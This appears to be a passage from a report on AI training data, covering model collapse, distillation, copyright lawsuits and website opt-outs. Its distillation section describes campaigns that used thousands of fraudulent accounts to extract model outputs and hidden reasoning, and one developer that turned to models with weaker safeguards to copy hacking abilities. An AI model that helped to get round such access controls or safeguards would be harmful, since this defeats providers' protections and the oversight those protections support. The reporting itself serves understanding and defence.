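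It is also unclear whether abstract data helps much when a developer has some text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* tested simpler sources, such as nested brackets and patterns on a grid, which did not adapt to the learner. With 100 million tokens of text and a fixed amount of computing power, repeating the text gave a lower loss than using part of that computing power to train on abstract data first. When the abstract data came with extra computing power, brackets and grid patterns helped models that had 50 million or 100 million tokens of text. The benefit disappeared by 1 billion tokens, perhaps partly because the models lost much of what they had learned from the abstract data once they started training on text. This kind of data looks most useful to a developer who has computing power to spare but very little text.

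### Model collapse

Synthetic data can also make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for the decline that can occur when each new model trains on the output of earlier ones.

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and that each document a model writes is exactly as likely to mention it as a document in the model's training data. If the first model writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. A second model trained only on those documents would then learn nothing about it, and neither would any later model. If every model is trained only on 1,000 documents written by the previous one, the chance that the disease disappears from the data within ten generations is about 84 percent.

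Experiments in 2024 suggested that even limited use of synthetic data was risky. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found that errors rose greatly after a single generation. In a test with a small model and children's stories, they found that collapse could occur with as little as 1 percent synthetic data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can keep the original data. In their simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new synthetic data replaces the old data each time. If the new data is instead added to everything collected so far, generation n makes up only 1/n of the total and adds only 1/n² as much error as the first generation. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below 1.65 times its original value.

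*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a compatible result for another simplified case. If synthetic data replaces all real data, the guaranteed minimum error grows with each generation, and quadrupling the dataset only doubles the number of generations before that error reaches a given level. Keeping even 1 percent real data avoids this pattern.

Newer experiments with language models also give little support to the strongest warnings. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse after one generation of training on rephrased text, although mixtures with generated textbooks showed some of the predicted harm. Niklaus and colleagues found a milder loss of variety, with 7,619 of one model's 10,000 math problems beginning with the same word. Another model often left its solutions unfinished, but its problems were more varied and made better training data. None of these experiments followed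 large models through many generations, so models could still slowly lose rare knowledge.

Model collapse gives data owners less bargaining power than it might seem to. Developers have to keep human text in their training data, but they can reuse what they already have. The need for human text is a bigger obstacle for newcomers without such a collection.

### What owners can still withhold

Synthetic data weakens controls on training material most when the material teaches skills whose results can be checked. A company that sells programming exercises has little power over a developer with a good pretrained model, because the developer can generate exercises and check the answers by running the code. If the company refuses to sell more exercises, the developer may have to spend more on computing, but can probably still teach the model to program.

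Controls on facts remain more effective. The largest SYNTH model gave no answer for 20 percent of subjects from its source articles and 67 percent of subjects outside them. When it did answer, 82 percent of its checkable claims about the source subjects were correct, compared with 62 percent for the outside subjects. A comparable model trained on web text gave no answer for only 7 percent of the outside subjects and was right 81 percent of the time. Expanding the source text a thousandfold did not give the SYNTH model facts that were missing from the sources.

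The same applies to measurements and recent events. A model can write a plausible report of a drug trial that never took place, but only a real trial shows whether the drug works. *Motif 3* gives March 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff because its newest training data dates from then. To learn about later events, the model would need new reports from people or instruments.

Specialized documents can also remain valuable when developers rephrase them. PleIAs and its partners adapted their 594-million-parameter model to telecommunications with synthetic text based on technical standards and Wikipedia. Another model graded its answers to 50 questions, and it scored 67.8 out of 100, compared with 58.7 for a version adapted with synthetic text based on Wikipedia alone and 27.8 for the unadapted model. The sources came to only about 93 million tokens. If the best source in a field is this small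 and its owner keeps it private, a developer would find it hard to replace.

An owner who has already published a text is in a weaker position, because anyone who can read it can rephrase it and pass on a version without the original sentences. The owner may then have a legal claim but no simple way to find the rephrased version, since searching the training data for the original wording would miss it. Disclosure rules would help only if they required developers to name the source texts for their synthetic data.

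## Distillation: learning from another model's answers

The makers of SYNTH relied on models that other companies had trained. Distillation is a more direct way to use such models. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Unlike the Stanford team's ensemble, a teacher from another company can pass on the benefit of data that the student's developer never had.

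### What a teacher passes on

Suppose a training text reads "the doctor prescribed antibiotics". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "antibiotics" came next. A teacher might give "antibiotics" a probability of 90 percent, "penicillin" 9 percent and "rest" 1 percent, so the student also learns which other words would have made sense.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, combined both signals in one loss, which in its usual form is:

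L = (1 − w) × [−ln q(y)] + w × T² × [−Σ p_T(i) × ln q_T(i)]

The first part is the ordinary loss, where q(y) is the probability the student gives to the correct token y. The second part compares the student's probabilities, q_T, with the teacher's, p_T, across every possible token i. The weight w sets the balance between the two parts. T is a temperature that evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. At T = 2, the teacher's 90, 9 and 1 percent become about 70, 22 and 7. The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence roughly constant when T changes.

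In one experiment, the researchers removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The teacher had learned from 3s, and its probabilities showed how closely each remaining image resembled a 3. After the researchers adjusted a single parameter, the student recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

In one experiment, researchers trained a speech recognition model on 3 percent of the available data. It classified 44.5 percent of the test sounds correctly when it learned from the labels alone, and 57.0 percent when it learned from a teacher model trained on all the data. A model trained on all the data with labels scored 58.9 percent, so learning from the teacher recovered 87 percent of the accuracy lost to the missing data.

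Commercial services usually show customers a model's text but not its full probabilities. A developer can still train a student to predict that text, using the same loss as in pretraining. The text carries less information than the probabilities, but a teacher's answer can be more useful than a web page of the same length. The developer chooses the question, so the answer can address a skill the student lacks. The developer can also discard wrong answers. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps, failed attempts and checks, which human authors usually leave out.

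DeepSeek measured the value of learning from another model's answers in its 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, so the copy learned from its own attempts. That copy solved 47 percent of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. A second copy, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, solved 72.6 percent.

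### From DistilBERT to a thousand examples

DistilBERT, from 2019, is an early distilled language model. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the computing power. That 3 percent excludes the computing power used to train BERT. DistilBERT trained on the same collection of books and Wikipedia articles as BERT, so it saved computing power but not data.

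By 2025, a very small set of examples could greatly improve a model that had already finished pretraining. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected about 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, then used them to fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They also tried other selections and tested each version on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME:

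| Examples used for fine-tuning | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen carefully | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

The carefully selected set did almost as well as one 59 times larger, but the test had only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two could be due to chance.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *LIMO*. They fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 model on 817 examples, and its AIME score rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. An older Qwen model of about the same size scored only about 10 percent after fine-tuning on the same examples, so the difference must come from what the two models had already learned.

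A few examples are enough only because the model is already pretrained, as in the Python experiments of Hernandez and colleagues. Anyone can download the pretrained model, Qwen2.5.

### New ability or ability already present

If a thousand examples mainly bring out an ability the student already had, withholding them achieves little, because other examples would work as well. But if they add an ability, the teacher provides something the student's developer cannot easily get elsewhere.

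Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 17,000 worked solutions and tested the effect of damaging them. Using solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, while disrupting the logical order of the steps lowered it much more. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model how to organize a long solution, using mathematics it had already learned.

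In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the original model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts. This happened with reinforcement learning. But a model distilled from R1 stayed ahead of the original no matter how many attempts they allowed, so distillation had added solutions that the original model was unlikely to find. The distilled model had learned from the set of about 800,000 examples, though, and a set of 1,000 might not have the same effect.

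Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) help reconcile these findings in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. In their experiments with small models, distillation increased the range of problems a student could solve only when the teacher's answers contained knowledge the student lacked. When the answers conveyed only a style of reasoning, the student became more reliable on easier problems and worse on the hardest.

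Training on a small set of examples mostly helps a model use what it already knows. To add knowledge, the training answers have to contain it. A developer who wants a teacher model's knowledge of thousands of obscure subjects has to ask about them, but a few hundred well-chosen questions may be enough to copy its way of reasoning. Owners of many separate facts are therefore better protected against distillation than owners of a way of reasoning, as they are against synthetic data.

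### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American companies, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, recounts that OpenAI and Microsoft had already claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on ChatGPT's output. In testimony to Congress in April, Mahmood said that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

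Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and Claude's response to it. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

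| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

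The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. The report also alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed their own customers' conversations, including sensitive information, to Claude and trained on the responses. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected, and that some companies had Claude grade other models' answers. The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. However, Anthropic can see requests that outsiders cannot, and it says industry partners confirmed some of its February findings.

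On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

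Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The advisory also says that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's report says that Zhipu tried to distill Fable and gave up, but it doesn't describe Moonshot succeeding. Other evidence supports the general accusation, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what.

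Chinese researchers have described distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI's models to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers confirm the practice but give little evidence of how much it contributed to the companies' leading products.

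### The Chinese response

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method in general, but objects to covert, large-scale copying without permission.

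In July, China's commerce ministry in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Chen and Zhang's article in the state-run Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), quotes Tian Feng as saying that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article appeared.

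DeepSeek responded to the claims about R1 in supplementary material to its 2025 paper in *Nature*, saying that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's output, but that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, a developer that is denied access to a teacher model can still learn from it, because the teacher's customers post its answers online.

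SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found the accusations ironic because Anthropic had trained its own models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. AI companies that want to restrict training on their models' answers want a right that many authors and publishers also want over their own work.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

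*The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. In April, Chan had told a House committee that China's top models were behind by several months or more. The real gap may be wider, because these comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released to the general public. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also warned that distilled products may appear to match American ones only on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International.

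Patel treats the short lag as evidence that data drives AI progress. Patel argues that rivals can get data from a model's public interface, but not its training settings or the small changes to its design. If those settings and changes had produced most of the progress, catching up should have been harder. Rivals can also start copying quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

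However, a teacher's answers reflect everything that made the teacher good, including its training methods. If a company discovers a better form of reinforcement learning, its model's answers improve, and another developer can train a student on those answers without knowing the method. The ease of copying a model therefore does not show whether the model's progress came from data or from algorithms.

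Methods can also spread without distillation. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and parameters. Luong argues that wide adoption leads to further improvements, and counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Developers also learn from one another's publications, so a company may catch up on design and training settings even if no public interface reveals them. Followers may also be able to buy some of the same kinds of expert demonstrations the leaders use.

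US officials and people close to the Chinese industry disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. According to AsiaOne, a US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic said in February that the Chinese companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

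Judging by volume, distillation could supply most of a company's fine-tuning data but very little of its pretraining data. If we assume that exchanges with Claude average 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens. The K2 Team used about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations in fine-tuning, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many as the exchanges would provide. Distillation could still explain much of a recent gain in coding or reasoning, since small datasets can have large effects. But it works best on a strong pretrained model, which Chinese developers had to build by other means.

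The public evidence does not separate these causes well enough to support the official's claim that distillation is the main one. A better test would compare how long Chinese developers take to match capabilities they can distill with how long they take to match those they cannot. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on its Mythos models, which are closed to the general public. If Chinese developers match those models' special abilities after the usual lag, distillation from them cannot be the reason. If those abilities take much longer to match than others, access to a teacher model probably matters a lot.

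### Control over the teacher

Distillation lets a developer avoid dealing with the owners of the original data. If a publisher licensed its archive to only one AI company, a rival could still learn from that company's model, and the publisher's contract would not bind the rival. But the rival would need the model's answers, so some of the publisher's bargaining power passes to whoever controls access to the model.

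Companies try to control distillation through their terms of use. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission. But distillation is not illegal, and an American company may find it hard to enforce a contract against a developer in China. Papers that openly describe training Qwen on OpenAI's answers suggest that the terms deter few people.

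Identity checks and bans make access more expensive but don't reliably stop it. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans those who fail. After it banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the requests soon resumed from other accounts. The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. Part of that increase may come from better detection, but the checks did not keep the companies out.

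Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. A student model trained on the summary misses many of the steps that made examples like those in *s1* valuable, but customers also lose a way to check Claude's work. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot obtained some of the full reasoning anyway, and it has since added more defenses. The final answer must stay visible because customers are paying for it.

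The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers. This could spoil a training set without alerting whoever is collecting it, but a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would also unknowingly get worse answers.

Restrictions on particular subjects have had some success. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees thought were weaker. A distiller blocked by one company can therefore go to a competitor, so the control is only as effective as the safeguards on the least protected model with the same ability.

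The absence of detected attempts to copy Mythos suggests that withholding a model from the public is more effective, but the developer loses most of the customers who would have paid for it. To balance that income against the risk of copying, a developer may delay general release, which would leave rivals less time to learn from the model before its successor appears.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction Chinese companies found to have distilled American models, SiliconANGLE reports. In April, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to Xiao in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Sanctions could cost a company foreign business, but its models would keep the capabilities they had already gained from distillation.

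It is also unclear how much chip limits can help. Anthropic argues that export controls restrict large-scale distillation because it needs advanced chips, which is plausible for a company processing hundreds of billions of tokens. But the *s1* experiment used about seven processor-hours, so no realistic chip limit would stop someone from improving an existing model with a thousand good examples.

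These measures apply only to teachers that a company still controls. Some of the solutions in *LIMO* came from DeepSeek's R1, whose parameters anyone can download and whose license permits distillation. A developer with its own copy of a teacher needs no account and can see the teacher's full probabilities. If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, controlling access to a closed teacher protects a given ability for about that long, because an open model with the same ability can then serve as the teacher.

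## Licensing, copyright and refusal of consent

When a rival trains on an AI company's answers, the company has little protection beyond its terms of use. Authors and publishers also have copyright, so they can license their work to a developer, refuse, or sue a developer that copies it anyway. How much these options achieve depends largely on what the developer would lose by going without the work.

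### What limits the price

Suppose a model trained with a news archive would earn a developer $10 million. With free web text instead, it would earn $8 million, and the text would cost $500,000 to clean. The developer does $2.5 million better with the archive, so that is the most it should pay:

Highest price = value with the owner's data − (value with the best substitute − cost of the substitute)

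The owner should not accept less than the license would cost it. If readers would cancel $4 million worth of subscriptions because the chatbot answers their questions, and the developer would pay less than that, the owner should refuse.

A developer willing to copy without permission has a second limit on what it will pay for a license. If it expects a 20 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $5 million, copying costs it $1 million on average, so it won't pay more than that. Stronger copyright raises this limit, but it can't push the price above $2.5 million, because the developer would then use the web text instead.

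Efficient learning mainly affects the first limit. If a new method makes web text nearly as useful for training as the archive, the archive's price falls toward zero, however strong the owner's legal rights. If the method instead gets more out of the archive than web text, the price can rise.

Once a developer has copied the work, it can no longer choose to go without it, so the first limit no longer applies. The price then depends only on what a court might award.

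### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment so far, the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was for copying that had already happened. Authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies can train on books they have legally bought, but that this did not excuse the pirated copies (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026).

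The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated July 20, approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees. By April, owners had claimed 91 percent of the works, and valid opt-outs covered 1,802. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

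The $3,000 is a poor guide to what a book is worth as training data. A book of 100,000 words comes to about 125,000 tokens, so at the same rate a training set of 15 trillion tokens would cost $360 billion. The amount reflects legal risk. The notice to class members said a court could award up to $150,000 per work, which would have come to $72 billion for the whole list. These awards are set per work, so getting a model to learn more from each book does not reduce what its developer owes for pirating one.

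The settlement also did not give Anthropic a license for future use. It ends claims about past copying for training, but copyright owners can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. Alsup's ruling that training was fair use still stands, although Silicon Canals notes that it does not bind courts in other cases.

If other courts follow Alsup, a publisher that sells copies to the public would have very little power over training. A developer could buy one copy, scan it and train on it, so a training license would be worth little more than the price of the book plus the cost of scanning it. An owner who has never sold copies, or who makes customers sign a contract first, would be in a much better position.

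### Whether training itself needs permission in the United States

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about books, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria thought authors could often win by showing that AI-written books were crowding out their own, a theory known as market dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case.

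Neither judge would count the loss of training fees as harm to the authors, since that assumes they were entitled to the fees. A Delaware court had taken a different view that February, in a suit by Thomson Reuters against the legal search company Ross Intelligence. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the threat to Thomson Reuters' opportunities to license its data counted against Ross. If courts accept that kind of harm, selling licenses improves an owner's chances of winning a lawsuit, which in turn makes it easier to sell more licenses.

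Ross lost its appeal on September 29, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind by a US appeals court. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* explains how Ross built its product. Ross already had about 10 million court opinions that anyone may copy, but it lacked examples of which passage answers which question. Thomson Reuters' editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and link each one to the relevant passage. A contractor turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and Ross trained on about 25,000 of the resulting memos. The trial court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

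Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a license, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026). Ross got the material anyway. The lawsuit had more effect than the refusal, since Ross closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the case. Thomson Reuters controlled a small set of expert judgments, and millions of free documents were a poor substitute for it. A more efficient learner would still have needed that set or something like it.

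The ruling may not apply widely. The judges called it an ordinary copyright case about a company that wanted to compete directly with the copyright owner, and Ross's system only retrieved existing passages. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately in pending generative AI cases.

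The biggest of those cases, in New York, combines a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counted 56 outside briefs by early November. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion, though a court may count a collection of articles as a single work.

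OpenAI argues that training transforms the articles into something new and that its models rarely repeat them. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to a case-tracking site's summary (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The US Justice Department has taken OpenAI's side on training. In its filing, the department warned that requiring paid licenses would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, 2026) and called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026).

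### A developer that doesn't need the work

Needing less training data can weaken a developer's defense in court, as a dispute over song lyrics shows. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers object that Anthropic trained Claude on their lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic replied that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text on the public internet, that lyrics were a tiny part of what it collected, and that it had not sought them out.

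Anthropic's claim that it does not need the publishers' lyrics is a good reason not to pay much for them. But PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) recounts the publishers' argument that if Anthropic has no particular need for the lyrics, it has no justification for copying them. The publishers rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, under which courts consider what justifies the use of a particular work.

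Both sides have a point, because all the text together is worth much more than any one part. Better data efficiency strengthens the publishers' argument, since a developer that can build an equally good model from a tenth of the web will find it harder to convince a judge that it had to copy the rest. The same advance can therefore lower the price an owner could get in a voluntary deal and raise the developer's legal risk if it copies without one.

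The court had not ruled on this by late October, when the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" at a hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In November, a California judge dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic and its chief executive had taken lyrics from over 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that the publishers may amend their complaint.

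### Opting out in Europe

Under European Union law, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right to do so. For material online, the reservation must be machine-readable. If this rule covers AI training, owners can refuse only by reserving that right before the work is copied.

The EU's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges on November 3 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would dismiss the questions about training because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles and because training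 is not an "online use" of them. He discusses training anyway, and finds that applying the text and data mining exception to it would neither conflict with normal use of the works nor unreasonably harm their owners.

Szpunar's opinion is less favorable to Google on how its Gemini chatbot, after training, looks up articles to answer questions. An answer that lets people skip the article may infringe the publisher's rights, and so may scraping past a paywall, but facts remain free to use (Rijo, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, 2026). The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026).

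In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who objected that LAION, a nonprofit, had downloaded a picture while building a dataset for AI training. The website's ban on automated copying was written in ordinary English, and the court did not accept that this was machine-readable when LAION made the copy in 2021. A month earlier, a regional court in Munich had ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs almost word for word. The court held that the models therefore contained copies of the lyrics, and that the mining exception does not cover such copies.

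The Munich decision creates a legal risk for developers that train on scarce text for many epochs, since their models may memorize it. Strong weight decay and similar techniques may therefore have legal as well as technical value.

In November 2025, Britain's High Court came to nearly the opposite conclusion about what a model contains. It held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy, because the finished model did not store the Getty Images photographs used to train it. Getty had also sued over the training itself, but dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. An owner's refusal may therefore have little effect in one country if the developer trains the model in another and imports it.

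### What happens when websites refuse

Most website owners who refuse consent do so without a lawyer. They use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site, but crawlers can ignore the request.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training datasets, examined about 14,000 web domains in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Within a year, robots.txt files had come to fully restrict about 5 percent of the tokens in C4, a widely used selection of web text from 2019, and about 28 percent of the tokens from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4.

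*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. The share of reputable sites that refused at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to about 60 percent in May 2025. Only about 9 percent of the misinformation sites did so. A developer that respects every refusal may therefore lose more text from reputable sites than from misinformation sites.

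Some companies are trying to help websites sell access to AI developers instead of refusing it. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and tested a system that charges them for each page. Two months later, a group of internet companies and publishers introduced Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a site state its terms in its robots.txt file. The terms can include a fee for every crawl or for every AI answer that draws on the page. These systems make it easier to agree on a price, but developers can still replace a page with other data as easily as before.

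In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses when its developer respects refusals. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text, with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Excluding those sites hardly affected general knowledge, but removing the major publishers reduced performance in specialized fields such as biomedicine. Larger models might also miss rare facts that models this small would not have learned anyway.

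The Swiss project behind Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, used the same approach on a much larger scale. It trained the model on 15 trillion tokens and applied the 2025 opt-outs to older crawls too. A developer can therefore honor opt-outs and still assemble a training set as big as Llama 3's.

### Refusing together

One owner among thousands has little effect by withholding text, because other text fills the gap. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the effect when owners act together. Take a dataset of 500 billion tokens in which 100 owners each hold an equal and equally useful share. If one owner leaves, the model's loss rises by 0.0004, and 90 times that is 0.036. If 90 owners leave together, the loss rises by 0.14, about four times as much, because each departure raises the loss more when less text remains.

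In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a company. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against a system that recommends films based on users' ratings. They concluded that strikes could hurt the system, depending on how many people took part. *Data Leverage* (2021), by Vincent and other colleagues, adds that users can feed a system misleading data or give their data to a competitor.

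Film ratings are a favorable case for strikers, since a recommender depends on current data about its own users' tastes and about new films. Web text is harder to withdraw because developers already have copies, a strike would need people across the world to take part, and anyone who stays out can sell at a better price. More efficient learning makes an effective strike harder still, because models can learn more from the remaining text. The *Bartz* class action solved the coordination problem by including, by law, every eligible owner who didn't opt out, so Anthropic had to bargain with nearly all of them at once.

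### Models trained only on openly licensed text

If all unlicensed text became unavailable, developers would be left with works whose copyright has expired and works whose owners let anyone use them. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, old books, government documents and transcripts. They left out pages with doubtful licensing because people often attach open licenses to work they don't own.

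They then trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both did about as well overall as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text, but scores on some individual tests differed widely. On a broad exam of school and professional subjects, the first Comma model scored about 42 percent and Llama 1 about 35. On a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, Comma scored about 63 percent and Llama 1 about 76. Open sources contain plenty of science and code but few of the blogs, forums and how-to pages in which people describe ordinary life.

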